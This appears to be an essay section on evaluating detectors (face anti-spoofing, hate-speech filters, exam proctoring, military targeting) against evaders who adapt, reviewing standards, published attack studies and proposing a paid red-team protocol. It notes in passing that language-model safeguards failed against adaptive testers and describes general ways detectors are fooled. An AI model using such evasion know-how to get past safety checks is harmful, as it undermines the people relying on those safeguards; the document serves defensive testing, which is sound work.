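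Deterrence works only if the operator can find and punish evaders. It can work on drivers and students, who have a registered car or a degree to lose. It fails against someone who can open a new account in a minute, and it means little to a soldier whose truck is already a target. In those cases, detection alone has to keep the miss rate within the tolerated limit.

The remaining choice is not to deploy the system, as when the University of Waterloo stopped using its AI-text detector. Supporters of deployment can fairly object that the human alternative also fails, since invigilators miss smart glasses and pilots fall for wooden decoys. The answer is to hold that alternative to the same seven requirements.

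The case against deployment is strongest when a false alarm can kill, the enemy can easily produce false targets, and nobody has measured how often the system mistakes them for real ones. Anyone who wants a weapon to choose its own targets on a road that civilians also use should therefore have to show, before its first use, that its false-alarm rate stays below a very low limit even when an enemy is trying to cause false alarms.

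## How should an evaluation anticipate counter-adaptation?

If a specification limits the miss rate after evaders have adapted, the system needs to be tested against people who can adapt. Most tests use a fixed test set, which developers choose in advance and which stays the same however the system responds. In an adaptive evaluation, the people trying to defeat the system can learn from its responses and change their approach.

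Fixed test sets are still useful because they cost little to rerun, let buyers compare products on the same cases, and show whether an update has brought back an old weakness. But they don't include people who try another trick when one fails. DARPA learned how weak its sensor was only when the rules let the Marines choose how to approach it.

### Defenses that failed when attackers adapted

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses against computed attacks, all from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper argued that its defense worked even against an attacker with full access to the model. Computed attacks usually follow the model's gradient, and seven of the defenses made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness. The models could still make the same mistakes, but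 the standard attacks no longer found them, so the defenses looked strong. Athalye and colleagues designed new attacks that stayed within the limits each paper had set for the attacker, and these broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other partially.

Some results suggest that a test was too weak. For example, if random changes to the input cause errors that a computed attack misses, the attack isn't working properly. In a field test, a similar warning sign is that ordinary users keep beating a system that hired experts could not beat.

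Work in 2025 and 2026 found that many safeguards for language models stopped nearly every attack on a fixed list but failed against testers who could adapt their attacks.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite problem, in which a study gives the attacker more access than real attackers have. One published attack, which hides a hospital employee's improper access to patient records from monitoring software, assumes that the employee knows the software's inner workings. The attack does worse when the employee sees only part of the week's record requests, but even 30% of them would be nearly 25,000, while Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see about 140. Real attackers also have to explore a system before they can beat it, and some simple checks can detect that exploration because it looks so unlike normal use.

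An evaluation should let attackers adapt against the whole system, but only with the access, time and money that real evaders would have.

### What a clean result can prove

If each attempt to beat a system has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that 60 attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. At *p* = 5%, this is 4.6%, so 60 failures in a row rule out success rates above about 5% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. After *n* attempts without a success, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 attempts without a success, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

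Sixty failed attempts with one mask provide little evidence about a different mask. If evaders can think of 20 independent tricks, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Once someone shares a trick that works, other evaders stop using the ones that fail. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing whether face and fingerprint systems can recognize fakes, gives an example with ten types of fake. One system catches every fake of nine types and none of the tenth, so it catches 90% overall. Another catches 85% of fakes. The first system has the higher average but catches nothing once all attackers use the tenth type.

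The first system becomes worse than the second long before every attacker knows about the tenth type. Let *w* be the share who know, and suppose they always use it while the rest choose a type at random. The first system's miss rate is then *w* + 0.1(1 − *w*), which exceeds the second system's 15% once *w* passes about 6%.

### Tests that put a price on the attack

The most developed practice of this kind is testing for presentation attacks, such as when people showed game characters' faces to Discord's age check. The ISO/IEC standard defines a miss rate, the share of fakes of one type that the system accepts as genuine, and a false-alarm rate, the share of genuine people it classifies as fake. It also defines attack potential, which covers the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. For a given attack potential, the standard uses the miss rate for the most successful type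 of fake, because an informed attacker would choose that type.

The ISO/IEC 30107-3 standard doesn't limit the cost of a fake. The well-known levels based on time and cost belong to iBeta, a testing laboratory, according to VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*. iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) limits materials at Level 1 to $30 for each type of fake, such as a printed photograph or a paper mask. When the laboratory tests only whether the product can recognize fakes, all 900 attempts must fail. Level 2 allows $300, enough for latex or resin masks, and up to 1% of 750 attempts may succeed.

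Level 1 covers six types of fake, so a product that passes has stopped about 150 attempts with each type. That puts its miss rate for any one type below about 2%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the fakes copy only ten people and attempts with the same fake tend to have the same result.

Level 3, which iBeta introduced in 2025, comes closer to an adaptive evaluation because testers get more time and can use custom-made tools such as hyper-realistic masks. Unidata's *iBeta Level 3 and the New Standards* reports that they can spend up to seven days preparing each type of fake, compared with two to four days at Level 2, with no fixed cost limit. According to a sponsored article in Biometric Update, *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, testers have time to think about every attempt and arrange the conditions to suit the system they are attacking. The identity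 company Yoti became the first to pass in January 2026, when several others were still trying (Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*).

Companies that fail testing may try once more, which is reasonable if they have improved the product. An unchanged product with a 50% chance of passing each time has a 75% chance of passing at least once in two attempts, so buyers should ask how many attempts it took to pass.

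The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets the industry group's rules for certifying fingerprint and face readers for passwordless login. A laboratory makes 14 types of fake, four of them tailored to the product, and tries each type 150 times. At the stricter level, no more than ten of the 150 attempts (about 7%) may succeed with any type.

The same certification level requires that strangers who make no effort to deceive the system get in less than once in 10,000 attempts. The certificate tolerates a success rate about 700 times as high for people with a fake. An ordinary accuracy test measures only the rate for strangers, and the FIDO Alliance notes that this rate provides no information about a dedicated attack.

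The 7% limit is also lenient in practice. If attempts are independent, a fake that succeeds 10% of the time will stay within the limit in about 11% of tests. The rules allow users at most five tries at services that compare a selfie with an identity document. With a 7% chance of success on each try, a fake would get through about 30% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a fake that has failed once is likely to fail again.

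### NIST's results and the gaps in the tests

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 programs that look for fakes in ordinary photographs and video, using about 20,000 recorded attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations. All 82 tried to detect impersonation, in which an attacker wants the system to match them with someone else. Only 27 also tried to detect evasion, in which a person wants the system not to recognize them. The table shows the lowest miss rate for each type of attack in still photographs when a program flags 1% of genuine photographs.

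| Attack | Impersonation | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph on paper or a screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, with its edges and the person's hands out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Ordinary protective mask | Not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |

Each figure comes from whichever program did best against that attack, and no single program achieved them all. An evader facing only one program could therefore have a better chance of success. Combining the scores of four accurate programs worked better than the best single program against every impersonation attack and most evasion attacks. The results are three years old, and the programs may have improved since.

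Every program had a higher error rate when the edges of the photograph and the hands holding it were out of view. The programs had apparently relied partly on the edges and hands to detect fakes. They would have looked almost perfect in a test that included only pictures where the edges and hands were visible.

NIST kept six of the nine types of attack secret to discourage developers from tuning their programs to them. The FIDO Alliance instead requires laboratories to give the vendor the recipes for the fakes well before testing. That helps the vendor fix known weaknesses, but it makes the test a weaker measure of how the system handles fakes the vendor has not seen. The ISO/IEC standard warns that results for one set of fakes can't be assumed to apply to another, and estimates that materials for fake fingerprints alone could yield tens of thousands of types.

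None of the three tests directly covers injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds a video to the software without showing anything to the camera. The FIDO Alliance requires vendors to document their protection against these attacks, and the laboratory checks the documents. NIST also left out special sensors and systems that ask the user to move, both of which could catch more fakes. The tests don't cover borrowed faces either, because those faces are real.

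Most of these tests are also only partly adaptive. NIST used archived images, so no attacker could react to a program's output. FIDO's laboratories tailor some fakes to the product, but they make a set number of attempts and gain nothing by succeeding.

### Searching for failures

Some fixed tests check for particular weaknesses. HateCheck (Röttger et al., 2021) tests hate speech detectors with 3,728 short posts in 29 groups. Each group tests one ability, such as recognizing a slur with an altered spelling, or leaving alone a post that quotes hate speech to condemn it. Google's Perspective detector caught nearly 90% of the hateful posts but wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones. The researchers had written the harmless posts to resemble hateful ones, so the false-alarm rate on everyday posts would have been much lower. With separate scores, developers can see which ability to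 fix, and it is harder to hide many false alarms behind a high catch rate.

A new code word enters HateCheck only when someone adds it. Dynabench, a platform that Facebook researchers launched in 2020, instead collects new cases from people trying to fool the current model. A person writes an example, sees the model's answer at once and can try again. Developers then retrain the model on the new examples and start another round.

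Vidgen and colleagues used this method for hate speech and collected about 40,000 posts over four rounds. Models trained on later rounds were harder for the writers to trick and also did better on HateCheck. The HateCheck result is more useful, since a model can learn one group of writers' habits without becoming harder for anyone else to fool. Training against successive attackers also helped the Go programs, but a new attacker still found ways to beat them.

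*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test can miss by counting only single tries. It gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the related questions.

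Nobody was trying to fool the models as they answered, so these figures are not evasion rates. The writers also kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models failed it, so the questions are harder for models than typical easy ones. But an evader who can reword a message and send it again needs the model to fail only once, so consistency matters more to the operator than the average result. Google released only about a fifth of the questions, which makes it harder for developers to train on the rest. It is also offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find other tasks that the best models still fail (Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

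DARPA's SABER program, which began in 2025, aims to build a team that plays the enemy against AI-equipped ground and air vehicles in field exercises. The team plans to use physical tricks, electronic warfare, hacking and inputs computed to fool the AI, so it could test a striped truck and a jammed radio link together. DARPA has described the program's aims but has not published miss rates. The results will depend partly on whether the team tests crude tricks as seriously as sophisticated ones.

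### A protocol for an adaptive evaluation

An evaluation can combine these practices in one specification. For example, a hypothetical specification for a university's home exams could assume that cheaters have $100 and a week to prepare. It could require that at most half of them escape detection after adapting, and that the software flag at most 1% of honest candidates.

The university recruits 60 students who have no technical training and want the money, and divides them into six groups that don't know each other. It also recruits 300 students to take the exam honestly. A few experts can also look for tricks, since others may be able to use what an expert finds, as happened with KataGo.

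Each tester receives $100 per round and another $100 for getting forbidden help without getting caught. Testers keep a private record of what they did, which the organizers check before paying. The bonus gives testers a reason to keep trying other methods after their first idea fails, which the volunteers at Twente had little reason to do.

After each exam, testers learn whether the software flagged them and whether a reviewer accused them, and they may discuss the results within their group. Real students get this information more slowly, but they have years to collect it. If testers didn't learn the results, the evaluation would miss adaptation like that of the Roblox players, who changed their messages after seeing what the filter had blocked.

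The test has to include the people who review the system's flags. If reviewers knew that 60 of 360 exams contained cheating, they would check more carefully than usual. The organizers should mix the test sessions into recordings from a real exam, so that reviewers work at their normal speed and seldom see a cheater. The same applies to tests involving drone operators who approve strikes or moderators who read reported posts.

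After the first round, the developer repairs the software and the testers try again. The organizers rerun the earlier tricks and small variations on them, and record which still work. If a small variation still works, the repair has not stopped the trick. The honest students also take part in every round, because a repair can create false alarms.

The organizers record how much money and time each success took. Some testers never succeed, so averaging only the successful ones would make evasion look quicker than it is. The time by which a quarter of all testers have succeeded avoids this problem. Results from three rounds might look like this:

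| Round | Testers who got through | Best result in any group | Hours until a quarter had got through | Honest students flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 of 60 | 9 of 10 | 3 | 2 of 300 |
| 2, after one repair | 22 of 60 | 10 of 10 | 11 | 2 of 300 |
| 3, after two repairs | 18 of 60 | 4 of 10 | 16 | 10 of 300 |

The software fails in round 2. Although 37% of testers get through, which is within the limit on misses, one group has found a trick that works for all ten of its members, and the miss rate would approach 100% if that trick spread through the university. The second repair stops the trick but flags 3.3% of honest students, which also violates the specification.

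Two flags among 300 honest students don't prove that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, because a true rate of 2% would produce two or fewer flags about 6% of the time. Testing the limit properly requires either no flags among 300 honest students or a larger sample.

Testers who share tricks are also not independent, so the calculation for 60 separate attempts doesn't apply to them. Six groups are closer to six searches for a trick than to 60. If all six fail, other groups might still succeed, and adding separate groups would give the university better evidence than adding members to each one.

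### Sampling after deployment

Once the software is in use, the university can keep a few paid testers in every real exam and watch whether their success rate rises. This also measures response time, because the organizers know what day a tester first used a new trick.

Random checks estimate misses less efficiently than testers do. In the invented specification, about 100 of the 9,800 candidates the software doesn't flag have cheated. A random sample of 300 would contain about three of them, and reviewers might not recognize those three. But random checks can reveal a trick that no tester has thought of, so an operator with enough staff should use both testers and random checks. Operators can also watch what people do after the system blocks them, as Kaushik and Hasan did on Roblox.

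### Cost, leaks and unusual testers

An adaptive evaluation costs more than rerunning a test set. In the exam example, fees and bonuses for the testers could reach $36,000 over three rounds, and paying the honest students $20 per exam would add $18,000. The total of $54,000, before staff time, is $5.40 for each of the university's 10,000 candidates. A small college could not afford that, but a vendor could run most of the evaluation once for all its customers, and each customer would need to test only its own reviewers and settings.

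iBeta's projects take four to eight weeks at Levels 1 and 2, so companies already accept delays of this length where buyers demand a test. The effort should depend on the harm. A spam filter may need only a small prize for anyone who gets a message through, while a weapon that chooses its own targets needs a much longer search.

Testers may also post the tricks online or sell them, and a contract won't stop everyone. The operator can limit the damage by repairing a weakness before publishing it. Real evaders would probably also have thought of a trick that paid amateurs find in a week, so the test mainly gives the operator a chance to learn about it first. This argument is weaker for tricks that only experts find, which need tighter control.

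Secrecy can also go too far. The FIDO Alliance bars laboratories from giving a test report to anyone but the vendor and FIDO itself, and lets the vendor decide whether to share it more widely. A buyer may never see the details of a poor result that just met the limit. NIST's compromise was better. It published the miss rates for all nine types of attack but described only the types that several developers could detect. An operator could likewise publish the cost, time and success rate of each trick without explaining how it works.

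Paid testers risk less than real evaders, have less time, and may be better or worse at deception. A university can recruit its own students as testers, but an army can't do the same with enemy soldiers, and nobody should let testers send grooming messages to real children to test a filter. Soldiers from another unit can play the enemy, and adults can test a chat filter on a closed copy of the platform, but neither group will behave exactly as real evaders would.

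A successful attack in testing is stronger evidence than a failed one. If amateurs with $100 beat a system, real evaders with the same means probably can too, but if the amateurs fail, they may just have been poor testers. An evaluation can check their skill by also having them attack an older version of the system that people are known to have beaten. Testers who can't beat that version provide little evidence that the new one is safe.
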